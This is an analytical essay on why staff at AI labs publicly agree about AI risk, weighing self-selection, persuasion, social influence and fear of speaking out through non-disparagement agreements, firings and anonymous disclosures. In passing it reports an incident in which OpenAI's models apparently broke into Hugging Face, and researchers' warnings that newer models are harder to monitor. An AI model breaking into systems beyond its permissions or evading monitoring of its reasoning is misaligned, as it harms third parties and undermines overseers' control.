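Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he considered how the job might distort his views. He expected the company to be a very particular environment, perhaps an echo chamber, and thought that "people in general are quite epistemically permeable". He hoped that having already published his main views would protect him, and he planned to stay in touch with people who saw things differently. But he would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, because he saw no strong reason to mistrust his future conclusions. He also expected to be considerably more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders. If his level of worry later turns out to be typical there, either his views or the company's have changed.

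He decided to accept Anthropic shares for now, although he agreed with a critic that they create a real conflict of interest. He cited both the good he could do by donating the money and ordinary reasons such as security and family. He said he might give the shares up later.

In the comments under the essay, an Anthropic employee said that owning shares hardly affected their decisions, and that they didn't notice thinking about the shares at all when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a risk, but said other sources of bias seemed stronger, such as the social environment, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of knowing things outsiders don't.

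Bailey noticed the pull of a lab salary only after he pledged to give the extra away. He concluded that money can influence your thinking even if you believe you are indifferent to it. He also thought that the harder it is to make AI safe, the less good a safety researcher can do at a frontier lab. Someone who wants such a job therefore has a motive to believe that making AI safe is easier than it is.

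Bailey was only an applicant, and he expected to join Australia's AI safety institute instead, so his account can't show how working at a lab changes anyone. Carlsmith did join, but he kept the financial incentive, so he has no comparison like Bailey's. In his March essay he discloses his employer but doesn't return to the question of how the job has affected his judgement. His case is weakest on Anthropic's conduct, where working there seems most likely to affect his views. He gave his opinion of it before he joined and hasn't given another since.

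### Four tests for persuasion

If evidence persuaded staff, four things should be true. Social influence needn't produce any of them.

1. People's views change soon after they get access to the evidence.
2. Their views change more on topics where they have private information.
3. Outsiders move in the same direction once the lab publishes the evidence.
4. Staff forecasts with definite dates turn out to be more accurate than outsiders' forecasts.

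**Change after access.** Carlsmith gained access to Anthropic's internal information in November 2025, and his published views on the danger had changed little by March. Curran's account fits the test, but Curran names no particular evidence. The Hugging Face attack should be more useful, because some OpenAI staff presumably had the logs for five weeks before METR's report. The July letter came out during those weeks, and about 3% of OpenAI's staff signed it, a third of the rate at Anthropic. This counts slightly against the idea that seeing such evidence makes people speak up, but the two workforces probably differed before the attack, and most OpenAI staff may have known no more about it than newspaper readers did. Only OpenAI could run a fair test, which would compare the employees who handled the logs with similar colleagues who didn't, using views that both groups recorded before July.

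The comments on the July letter roughly fit the idea that lab staff agree more on topics where they have private information. Signers mostly agreed that AI is advancing fast, a subject lab staff know a lot about. They disagreed much more about politics, where they know little that other people don't. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought the biggest threat was an arms race with China, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China on safety. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation at once, but Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was wary of how any government might use the technology.

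The pattern is weak evidence, because people who thought AI was slow had no reason to sign a letter about controlling its pace. The comments also record what signers thought at the time, not how their views had changed. The signers didn't all agree, even on technical matters. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, wrote that two cybersecurity benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. An anonymous Meta employee who signed the same letter thought people had exaggerated the advanced security abilities of frontier models.

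Testing whether the evidence changed outsiders' minds requires knowing what the same people thought before and after it came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered questions in April and May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, and could answer them again, but any change may be a reaction to other news since then. A clearer test would be to find AI researchers who haven't read METR's report, show it to a random half of them and ask everyone for a forecast. If the half who read it gave forecasts closer to the views of the OpenAI staff who had seen the logs than the other half did, that would suggest the evidence itself was persuasive.

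The politicians who responded to Axios's report in November wouldn't pass this test, because they were reacting to the alarm of people they trusted and hadn't seen the results that caused it. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year.

Scoring a forecast requires a probability, a date and a clear definition of the event. The comments on the July letter don't provide all three. Michael Tontchev of Meta, for example, thought superhuman AI was likely to arrive within three to ten years, but he gave no probability and didn't define "superhuman". His forecast also can't be shown wrong before 2036.

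Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose Pavel gives an 80% chance that a model will pass a certain test by the end of 2027, and an outsider gives 50%. If a model passes, Pavel scores 0.04 and the outsider 0.25. If none does, Pavel scores 0.64 and the outsider 0.25 again. One question shows little about who forecasts better, and twenty questions about AI progress in the same year may show only slightly more, because they all depend on how fast the field moved that year. Anyone who expected fast progress would score well on most of them in a fast year. Scorers would need results over several years, including some in which progress was slower than people expected.

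Chan's comment is an informal record of her forecasts, and not a good one. A good forecaster should be surprised in both directions about equally often, but AI has kept moving faster than she predicted. Rahtz's shock is similar. Working at a lab evidently didn't make their forecasts accurate, though they may still have been more accurate than those of most outsiders, who could have expected even slower progress.

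### Statements against the employer's interest

People are usually more believable when they say something against their own interest. Many lab employees own shares that would probably lose value if AI development slowed down, so their calls for a slowdown look sincere. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 essay made a similar argument about employees who warn of danger, but doubted that it would work on the public. Outsiders can't easily tell what is in a company's interest, and many of them think that talk of extinction is good for business. The commenter thought the argument would work better between colleagues, because an employee could say that the careful choice would cost them all money.

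The July letter is a poor example of a statement against the employer's interest, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so a junior employee at either company who signed it was publicly agreeing with her bosses.

A signature is weaker evidence of sincere support when management endorses the letter, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of a lab's staff sincerely want the tools for a slowdown. If management opposes the letter, 5% of those people sign it, and so do 0.5% of the rest. Each signer is then 91% likely to be sincere. If management endorses the letter, 10% of the sincere group sign, and so do 5% of the others, who have little to lose and may want to please their boss. The letter gets almost three times as many signatures, but each signer is only 67% likely to be sincere. By this reasoning, a signature from Meta, whose chief executive had criticised his rivals' gloomy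 talk, deserves more weight than one from Anthropic.

The letter also asked for tools to slow everyone down together, which would hurt a company much less than stopping alone and might even protect its lead. Carlsmith's March essay shows why mutual restraint can be attractive, using the example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if one gets there first and 60% if the other does, but only 10% if both go slowly. A country that believes these figures may well prefer to slow down as long as its rival does. Similarly, a slowdown is against an employee's interest only if she doesn't believe in the danger, or thinks it small compared with what her shares might be worth. Employees like that have little reason to ask for a slowdown, so even an endorsed letter is some evidence that its signers mean it.

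Some signers went further than the text their employers had endorsed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". His colleague Grace Atwood wrote that "safety receives reactionary, well intentioned, momentary attention" before the race resumes. Both described the labs' behaviour under their own names, which makes their comments harder to dismiss as flattery. But they blamed competition rather than their managers, and the same explanation appears in the letter Amodei signed.

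Carlsmith criticized Anthropic more bluntly in his first essay, writing that it had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that it might one day have to drop out of the race. Anthropic's communications staff saw the essay before he published it, and he started work there as planned. If Anthropic lets a new employee write this, its staff probably risk little by admitting that they fear AI, so such admissions are weaker evidence of sincerity than they would be at a company that punished such talk.

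When people make a large sacrifice for a view, it shows that they are sincere but not how they came to hold the view. Suppose Ruth has believed in rapid progress since graduate school, while Pavel changed his mind after reading a log. Both might give up their shares to campaign for a slowdown. Their sacrifice would rule out preference falsification (publicly stating a view they don't hold), but nobody could tell from it which of them had learned something at the lab.

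## Non-disparagement agreements, dismissals and anonymous disclosures

A company can take just a day to change the penalties for speaking out, while its employees' private views usually change more slowly. If staff start to say different things as soon as the penalties change, fear of those penalties is a more likely reason than persuasion. The penalties changed more than once at OpenAI between 2024 and 2026. In the same period, people at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the industry under their own names, anonymously and as they left, so their statements in each situation can be compared.

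### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The agreements would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of publicly known facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions.

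These agreements interfered with one of the best tests for attrition, asking former staff what they think. Before May 2024, a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI might have had no complaints, or might have signed an agreement not to criticise it. Someone who had signed could still say that AI is advancing fast or could cause human extinction. A reporter who called former staff could therefore have heard many of them agree with those claims and none dispute that OpenAI was behaving acceptably.

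OpenAI's promise made speaking out less risky for many former staff at once, but it may not be a clean natural experiment, because the scandal probably changed private views too. Someone who had thought well of OpenAI in April might have turned against it in May on learning what it had asked her old colleagues to sign. A few weeks after the promise, 13 current and former lab employees, most of them from OpenAI, signed the "right to warn" letter. Its first demand was for companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, a complaint the scandal had given people a new reason to make.

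Small counts also vary by chance. Suppose an average of two former employees a month criticised OpenAI in public before the promise, and five did in the month after it. If each of them decided independently, five or more would speak out in about one month in 19 even if nothing had changed. People who sign the same letter don't decide independently, because one organiser can persuade several friends to sign, and this makes high monthly counts more common.

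The promise also removed only some of the reasons for silence. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before they went to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI denied it had ever tried to prevent this. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, OpenAI said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except in specific cases where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. It still had confidentiality clauses that could limit some public statements. Bullock and Arnold add that a company's promise doesn't change the law, and that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage people from speaking even if the company would probably lose. So a small number of new critics after May 2024 could mean that many staff were still afraid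 to speak, or that few had been hiding criticism in the first place.

### State laws that narrowed non-disclosure agreements

A better natural experiment needs many more people, and a comparison group whose contracts stayed the same. Beginning in 2019, three American states passed laws that stopped firms from using non-disclosure agreements to silence workers about unlawful conduct, and that strengthened workers' protection against retaliation. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied how these laws affected reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. A redesign of the website or a national recession couldn't by itself explain a change that occurred only in those three states.

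Average ratings fell by about 5%, workers wrote more negative content in their reviews, and complaints about work to federal agencies increased. Reviewers were also less likely to conceal parts of their identity when they said something negative. That result is the most relevant to chilling because it suggests that people had been hiding from their employers, not just keeping quiet out of indifference. Sockin and Sojourner had found earlier, in *What's the Inside Scoop?* (2020), that negative information was scarce on Glassdoor, although job seekers found it more helpful, and that the people who supplied it were more likely to conceal their identity.

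A few previously silent critics could cause a 5% fall in a firm's average rating. If the average was 3.5 stars out of five, seven or eight new one-star reviews for every 100 existing reviews would lower it to 3.325. If a lab with 90 supporters for every ten open critics gained critics at that rate, its public agreement would fall from 90% to about 84%. That is closer to the mixture lab in the three-number model, where 80% privately agree, than to the silence lab, where 50% do. The laws removed only one source of fear, though, so the amount of hidden criticism could be larger. Alternatively, the same reviewers may have become harsher.

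Employers who can no longer silence their staff have a reason to treat them better, which would push ratings up. The fall in ratings is therefore more likely to reflect franker reviews than worse workplaces. But comparisons between states are less certain because the pandemic began soon after the first of these laws and affected workplaces differently from state to state. The laws also changed contracts and protection from retaliation together, so the fall can't show how much of the fear came from the contracts.

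*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found a similar effect in the business press. After states weakened non-disclosure agreements about misconduct, firms in those states received significantly more news coverage than comparable firms elsewhere. The articles became more negative and moved share prices more. The increase in coverage was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. Leading AI labs are highly visible, but they have far fewer employees than a big retailer.

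AI labs differ from these firms in other ways that matter more. The laws covered unlawful conduct such as harassment, whereas a lab employee may be worried about a model that is legal to release. She may also have much more money at stake than a typical Glassdoor reviewer. But some labs let their staff criticise them on social media, which few employers would tolerate. The effect probably has the same direction at labs, but the 5% figure doesn't apply to them.

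More than half of private-sector employers in the United States now use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*. A 2026 paper, *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, argues that the absence of complaints reveals less about a workplace as such agreements spread. Sockin and colleagues point out in the 2026 version of their study that non-disclosure agreements also make it harder for good employers to stand out. A lab whose staff sincerely thought it was careful would have trouble convincing outsiders if its rivals' staff were contractually barred from complaining.

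### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that staff there "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas he thought that people at Anthropic understood them. If he is right, private agreement with the risk claim is lower at OpenAI than at Anthropic, though this is one man's impression of two large companies.

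Two Anthropic employees who were staying on, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, agreed under their own names with much of what the resigning researcher had written. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, stressed he was speaking for himself. Marks wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align it. Anthropic was then reportedly weeks from listing on the stock market, so employees with shares had a lot to lose if investors became alarmed.

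This is strong evidence that not everyone at Anthropic is afraid to speak. But Marks and Hubinger were mainly supporting the risk claim, on which Anthropic largely agrees with them, and Hubinger also defended the company's efforts. It is much less clear whether someone could call Anthropic reckless, as Coxon did when he left, and comfortably keep working there.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

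On 10 September 2026, Mikita Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote the next day that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so. On 1 October, OpenAI fired both, along with Jasmine Wang, who had posted about the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026), OpenAI said the three had handled sensitive information outside established procedures.

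The fullest account is in the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with that person to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

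The researchers deny breaking the rules and say they were not the source of a press article about new model designs that are harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

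OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but they did not say what it was. In their statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they also promised that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

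Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI retaliated without seeing the evidence from the investigation. The timing looks suspicious, because all three researchers had publicly criticised the industry within the previous month. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). But 330 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter, and many others had posted alarming things without losing their jobs. Safety researchers who speak out also tend to be the ones who work with outside safety groups, so an honest search for a leak to such a group would probably lead to outspoken people. Balesni later said that part of him wished the cause was only a badly run investigation,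 with "paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

OpenAI's secrecy about why it dismissed the three researchers may do as much to silence their colleagues as the reason itself. If OpenAI had announced that the researchers sent a particular document to a particular person, their colleagues would know what to avoid. Since it didn't, cautious employees may avoid anything the three are known to have done, including joining public arguments and talking frankly to auditors. In their open letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

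The newsletter writer thezvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that no current OpenAI staff had commented on the firings, while former employees criticised them openly. Anthropic's staff had discussed Coxon's resignation much more freely a month earlier. This difference fits a chilling effect at OpenAI, but current staff may also have kept quiet because they didn't know the facts or thought a dismissal was a private matter.

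A researcher could test for a wider effect by counting how many of the 272 OpenAI employees who signed the July letter by name criticised the company or the industry online in the month before 1 October, and how many did in the month after. The 405 named signers from Anthropic would be the obvious comparison group. But Anthropic went public that autumn, and companies often restrict what their staff say around a stock market listing. Criticism might therefore have fallen at Anthropic too, which would make a fall at OpenAI look smaller than it was.

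OpenAI said it had punished staff for mishandling information, not for expressing opinions. If employees believe this, they may keep posting their estimates of the chance of extinction but stop sharing the test results that outsiders need to judge those estimates. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on.

### Unnamed sources in November 2026

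The people who spoke anonymously to Mills for Axios in November disagreed over whether OpenAI and Anthropic should keep training new models. They also described a debate about keeping future frontier models inside the companies instead of releasing them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

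Even if there were 30 sources and all of them worked at the two companies, they would be only about 0.2% of the staff. Their anonymity also doesn't show that they were discontented. Describing an unreleased model to a reporter would probably breach a confidentiality agreement, so even a contented engineer would have asked for anonymity.

Their complaints that executives had lost touch with the risks, or would choose profits over safety, are more revealing because they contain no trade secrets. IBTimes UK noted that the article included no response from executives to the accusation about profits, although Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The table compares who made each kind of claim in autumn 2026 and in comments on the July letter.

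| Claim | Current staff, by name | Unnamed sources | People who were leaving or had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is extremely dangerous | Hubinger, Marks, Balesni and many others | Many of Mills's sources | Coxon |
| The employer is handling it badly | Korbak, in general terms; Hadfield and Atwood, who blamed the race between labs | Several of Mills's sources, who blamed executives | Coxon |
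| Companies should stop training new models | None of those discussed here | Some of Mills's sources | None of those discussed here |

Staff were willing to state the risk claim under their own names, while the sharpest criticism of their managers came from unnamed sources or people who were leaving. We would expect this if chilling mainly affected the conduct claim. But the pattern could also arise if most staff sincerely approved of their managers, because a reporter looking for an unusual story would seek out the few who didn't. The table shows how people chose to state each view, but not how many hold it.

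### Senior and junior staff

Pay for the most sought-after researchers has reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi reports that their perks include favourable vesting schedules and wide freedom to post their opinions. Their objections can influence company leaders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions mainly reflected what it saw in its own technology.

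Hubinger and Marks, the two Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon, both lead teams. This is only weak evidence that junior staff are more afraid to speak publicly, because journalists are more likely to notice and quote team leaders. Seniority doesn't always protect people from being fired. OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni, who had led an influential paper on monitoring AI systems' reasoning, though they will presumably find another job more easily than an unknown colleague would.

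Marks wrote that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, several things could explain it:

- Senior staff may see more test results, which would be persuasion.
- They may have joined when the labs were small and attracted mostly people who worried about AI, which would be self-selection.
- They may have spent longer among worried colleagues, which would be social influence.
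- Junior staff may be just as worried but less willing to tell a team leader so, in which case chilling has distorted Marks's own impression.

Fear of speaking out seems the least likely explanation for agreement among staff at Anthropic, where the chief executive talks openly about the dangers of AI. It is more plausible at a company like Meta, whose chief executive has mocked his rivals' pessimism about AI.

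The organisers of the July letter could check whether junior staff are more afraid of being identified than senior staff, if they recorded signers' job titles. If 10% of the team leaders who signed did so anonymously, compared with 35% of the junior researchers, junior staff would appear to have more to fear. The organisers could publish those two percentages for all companies together without exposing anyone. The figures would leave out junior staff who were too frightened to sign at all, so the true gap would probably be wider.

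### Reporting channels and whistleblower laws

Staff who stayed quiet in public had some ways to raise concerns internally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that their whistleblowing policies covered credible safety concerns, even when no specific policy had been broken, and pressure to compromise safety standards. xAI said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. All four companies accepted anonymous reports. Joan could therefore have reported the shortened safety tests anonymously at most of the leading labs.

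An employee might still have doubted that reporting a concern was worth the risk. According to Transformer, OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Most of its staff are employed at will, so it can fire them without giving a reason, and those who lose their jobs could lose large future payouts. OpenAI also told the institute that its policy set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report, so an employee could wait months without learning whether anyone had read her complaint.

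The law offers some protection to people who take a concern to the government. Until recently, the main protection for staff at California's AI companies covered only reports that an employer had broken the law, as Bullock and Arnold explain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends protection to some reports of serious AI risks. But it sets a higher threshold for protected information and covers fewer kinds of worker than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The European Union protects people who report breaches of EU law.

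A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, even when the employer had broken no law. It would also bar companies from making staff sign away that protection. In December 2025, Transformer wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass soon. The bill would cover only reports made inside the company or to government officials, and it probably wouldn't cover fears about highly speculative future harms.

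These rules protect some kinds of speech much better than others. An engineer who finds that a model could help attackers shut down a power grid has a reasonable claim to protection if she takes the evidence to the authorities. An engineer who thinks that her company released a model two weeks too early has a weaker claim. Neither would have much protection if she gave internal documents to a reporter or an independent evaluator such as METR without permission. An employee who only wants to say that AI is dangerous may not need to reveal anything confidential, but whistleblower law won't necessarily save her job if she criticises her employer on social media.

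Companies could make silence easier to interpret by publishing how many reports they receive from staff and what happens to them. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, has campaigned for this, and told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. As of the end of 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures. A low number would still be ambiguous, because staff who don't trust a channel won't use it. But a company that received dozens of serious reports could hardly claim that its staff had no concerns.

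## What outsiders infer from agreement among staff

Concerns that staff report internally aren't public, so outsiders mostly judge lab employees by what they say in public. By late 2026, outsiders commonly interpreted these statements in one of three ways. Some thought staff knew something alarming and the public should listen, which assumes that staff agree because of persuasion. Others thought talk of doom helped sell AI and staff repeated it because it served their employer, which assumes self-selection or social influence. Others thought companies silenced their staff, so only people who had left told the truth, which assumes chilling. People cited the same statements to support all three views.

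### "They know something"

Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI monitoring group the Midas Project, told Nolan it was striking that so many employees of rival companies agreed on the July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Because the industry has many bitter rivalries, he called their consensus "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to".

There is a good case for taking the staff's agreement seriously. Staff use models that outsiders haven't seen, and they signed a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. Google employees have no obvious reason to repeat Anthropic's publicity. One lab employee has also claimed in an online discussion that people who know more about the technology generally become more worried about it.

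Johnston's conclusion follows only if signers based their view on something they saw at work. Because the labs are rivals, one company's publicity or pressure is unlikely to explain the agreement, but rivals can still hire from the same group of people. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a nonprofit called Evitable, guessed that many signers felt a general unease with many causes. If he is right, most of the signatures may not rest on any particular finding that an outsider could ask to see.

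The technology site Notebookcheck told readers who suspected the warnings were mostly marketing that they could now read the names of insiders who had signed the letter. The names are decent evidence that the signers are sincere, but they may have formed their views years before they joined. thezvi concluded more narrowly that the letter was evidence of how much support such a letter can get. That inference is safer because it concerns the signers' opinions, not whether they are right.

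### "Doom sells"

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to a report that Anthropic published in June 2026 about AI that builds itself. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. He called this kind of publicity "doom trolling". He argued that if the companies believe their own warnings, they must stop at once and try to stop everybody else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

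No carmaker would expect to sell trucks by announcing that they catch fire. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) explains why AI might be different. A burning truck is defective, whereas an AI system that could end civilisation must be extremely powerful, and investors who have put in hundreds of billions of dollars want to own something powerful. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks the risks may be real and that the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, so proof that staff are sincere wouldn't refute him.

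His argument is about the effect of the warnings, though, and reading them as marketing also requires a claim about their cause. A roofer profits if you believe that your roof is about to leak, but the belief may still be true. To conclude that staff hold a belief because it is good for the company, someone would have to show that the company selected people for it or that pay and colleagues instilled it.

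If warnings of doom helped sell AI, the companies with the most AI to sell should give the most warnings. Yet Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has mocked his rivals' gloom. In 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. He sounded more worried again in 2026, when OpenAI was both preparing to sell shares to the public and dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, so that change could reflect either marketing or real concern.

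In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) rebutted the marketing reading in detail. He also rejected the theories that companies want to distract people from present harms and that they want governments to ban their smaller competitors. He pointed to the AI Impacts survey, in which many researchers gave sizeable odds of catastrophe and 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. Most of the researchers had no company affiliation. He also showed that some leaders were worried long before they had companies. In October 2013, when he worked outside the technology industry, Dario Amodei discussed the danger from superintelligence at length with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate.

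Amodei already had these fears in 2013, which is strong evidence that he didn't invent them to sell Anthropic's products. It is also evidence of self-selection, because they can't have come from anything he saw at Anthropic. If Alexander is right that outsiders are just as worried as staff, agreement among staff also looks less like a warning based on what they have seen inside the labs, since that evidence has either changed few minds or already reached everyone. But the survey has no separate figure for lab staff, so it can't show whether the two groups are equally worried. Geoffrey Hinton, one of Alexander's unaffiliated experts, also worked at Google until 2023.

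In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, David Karpf (2026) accepts that staff believe what they say but thinks the public shouldn't believe them. He says practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking. Its members depend on it for careers, money and relationships, and he says they have talked themselves into the same extreme conclusions. This account combines self-selection with social influence and could explain why staff at rival labs agree. But Karpf gives no figures for how many lab employees belong to the movement, and a close-knit group can be right. He also says its members don't want the government to intervene, except perhaps to enforce accords reached by industry leaders. That is hard to reconcile with signers such as Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, who called for immediate binding regulation.

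### "Only leavers tell the truth"

William Saunders, who left OpenAI and signed the "right to warn" letter in 2024, said that the people who know most about frontier AI are "not fully free to speak" because of possible retaliation and broad confidentiality agreements (quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Insiders Say They're Being Silenced About Danger*). Matt Schimkowitz made a similar charge in November 2026 in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

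That autumn, some British staff of Google DeepMind were protesting against a contract clause that banned them for life from criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The clause became widely known when the research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work and that colleagues were scared of retaliation. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had left the same month for a similar reason, posted the clause's text from an agreement he had signed in 2024.

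From a gag clause, outsiders can infer that some criticism may be missing, but not how much, or what the silent staff would say. Some DeepMind employees found the clause in their contracts only after Liguori's interview, so it can't have been what kept them quiet before then. But staff can be afraid to speak even without such a clause. A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher recalled being vaguely afraid of speaking in public, even when losing the job would hardly have mattered.

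The gag reading also treats leavers as speaking for those who stay. Huamani found some support for this at Anthropic, where an employee reacted to Jacob Coxon's resignation by writing, "Jacob took the group chat public." But several of his colleagues then publicly agreed with him under their own names while still employed there. Leavers don't always criticise their old employer, either. When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI. He may have meant it, but OpenAI was still pressing departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements.

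### Why outsiders mix up the explanations

Outsiders see only the views that staff express publicly, and these can be the same whether staff were self-selected, persuaded or afraid to disagree. Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. Serazio saw the same post as part of the sales pitch, while the Anthropic employee in the group chat saw it as what colleagues had been saying in private all along. Readers could not tell from the post which of them was right about why other staff agreed.

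People also talk about a lab as if it had one mind. Newport's dilemma depends on what "these companies" truly believe, but the people in a company believe different things and have different amounts of power. An engineer may believe the warnings but have no say over whether the lab stops. An executive may also believe them but think that stopping would only hand the lead to a worse company. That may be a bad argument, but someone who accepts it is neither lying nor ignoring what they believe.

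Employees' pay is much easier to see than their earlier beliefs. Newspapers report valuations and stock market listings, so anyone can tell that staff stand to gain from their company's success. Finding out what Amodei thought in 2013 required a 62-page record of a private discussion. Most engineers have no such record, and readers tend to explain their opinions by the financial motive, which is visible.

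Outsiders also hear from people who leave, but these people aren't representative of the staff. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom are critics. In one year, 50 critics and 50 others leave. Reporters interview 20 of the critics and only two of the others, because contented people who change jobs rarely make news. Critics then make up 91% of the leavers readers hear from, although they made up only 20% of the lab.

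Leavers' criticisms also differ. *New York Magazine* interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职*, on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), reports that some feared losing control of AI, some opposed military work, and some thought research on unemployment was better done outside. Huxiu's writer concluded that they knew about the risks before they joined, that some joined because of them, and that what changed was their trust in the companies. If so, they self-selected on the risk claim and were persuaded of the conduct claim.

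Each reading suits somebody in a policy dispute, though that doesn't make it wrong. Johnston's watchdog group benefits when people take insiders' warnings seriously. Karpf wants to slow the industry through fights over data centres rather than letters from its staff, and his reading gives him a reason to discount the letters. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, described the most worried people in the field as having "an extremely distorted view of reality" (quoted in Ben Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*). The reading that staff are gagged supports campaigns to protect whistleblowers. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Shaunna Thomas of the political group Guardrails Alliance said that history tells us to listen to insiders and that OpenAI was punishing them, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.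 Her two claims are compatible, but the first depends on staff having learned something and the second on their being afraid.

### How much agreement should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that some claim about AI is true, and then learns that a lab's staff agree with it. How much she should change her estimate depends on how likely they would have been to agree if the claim were false.

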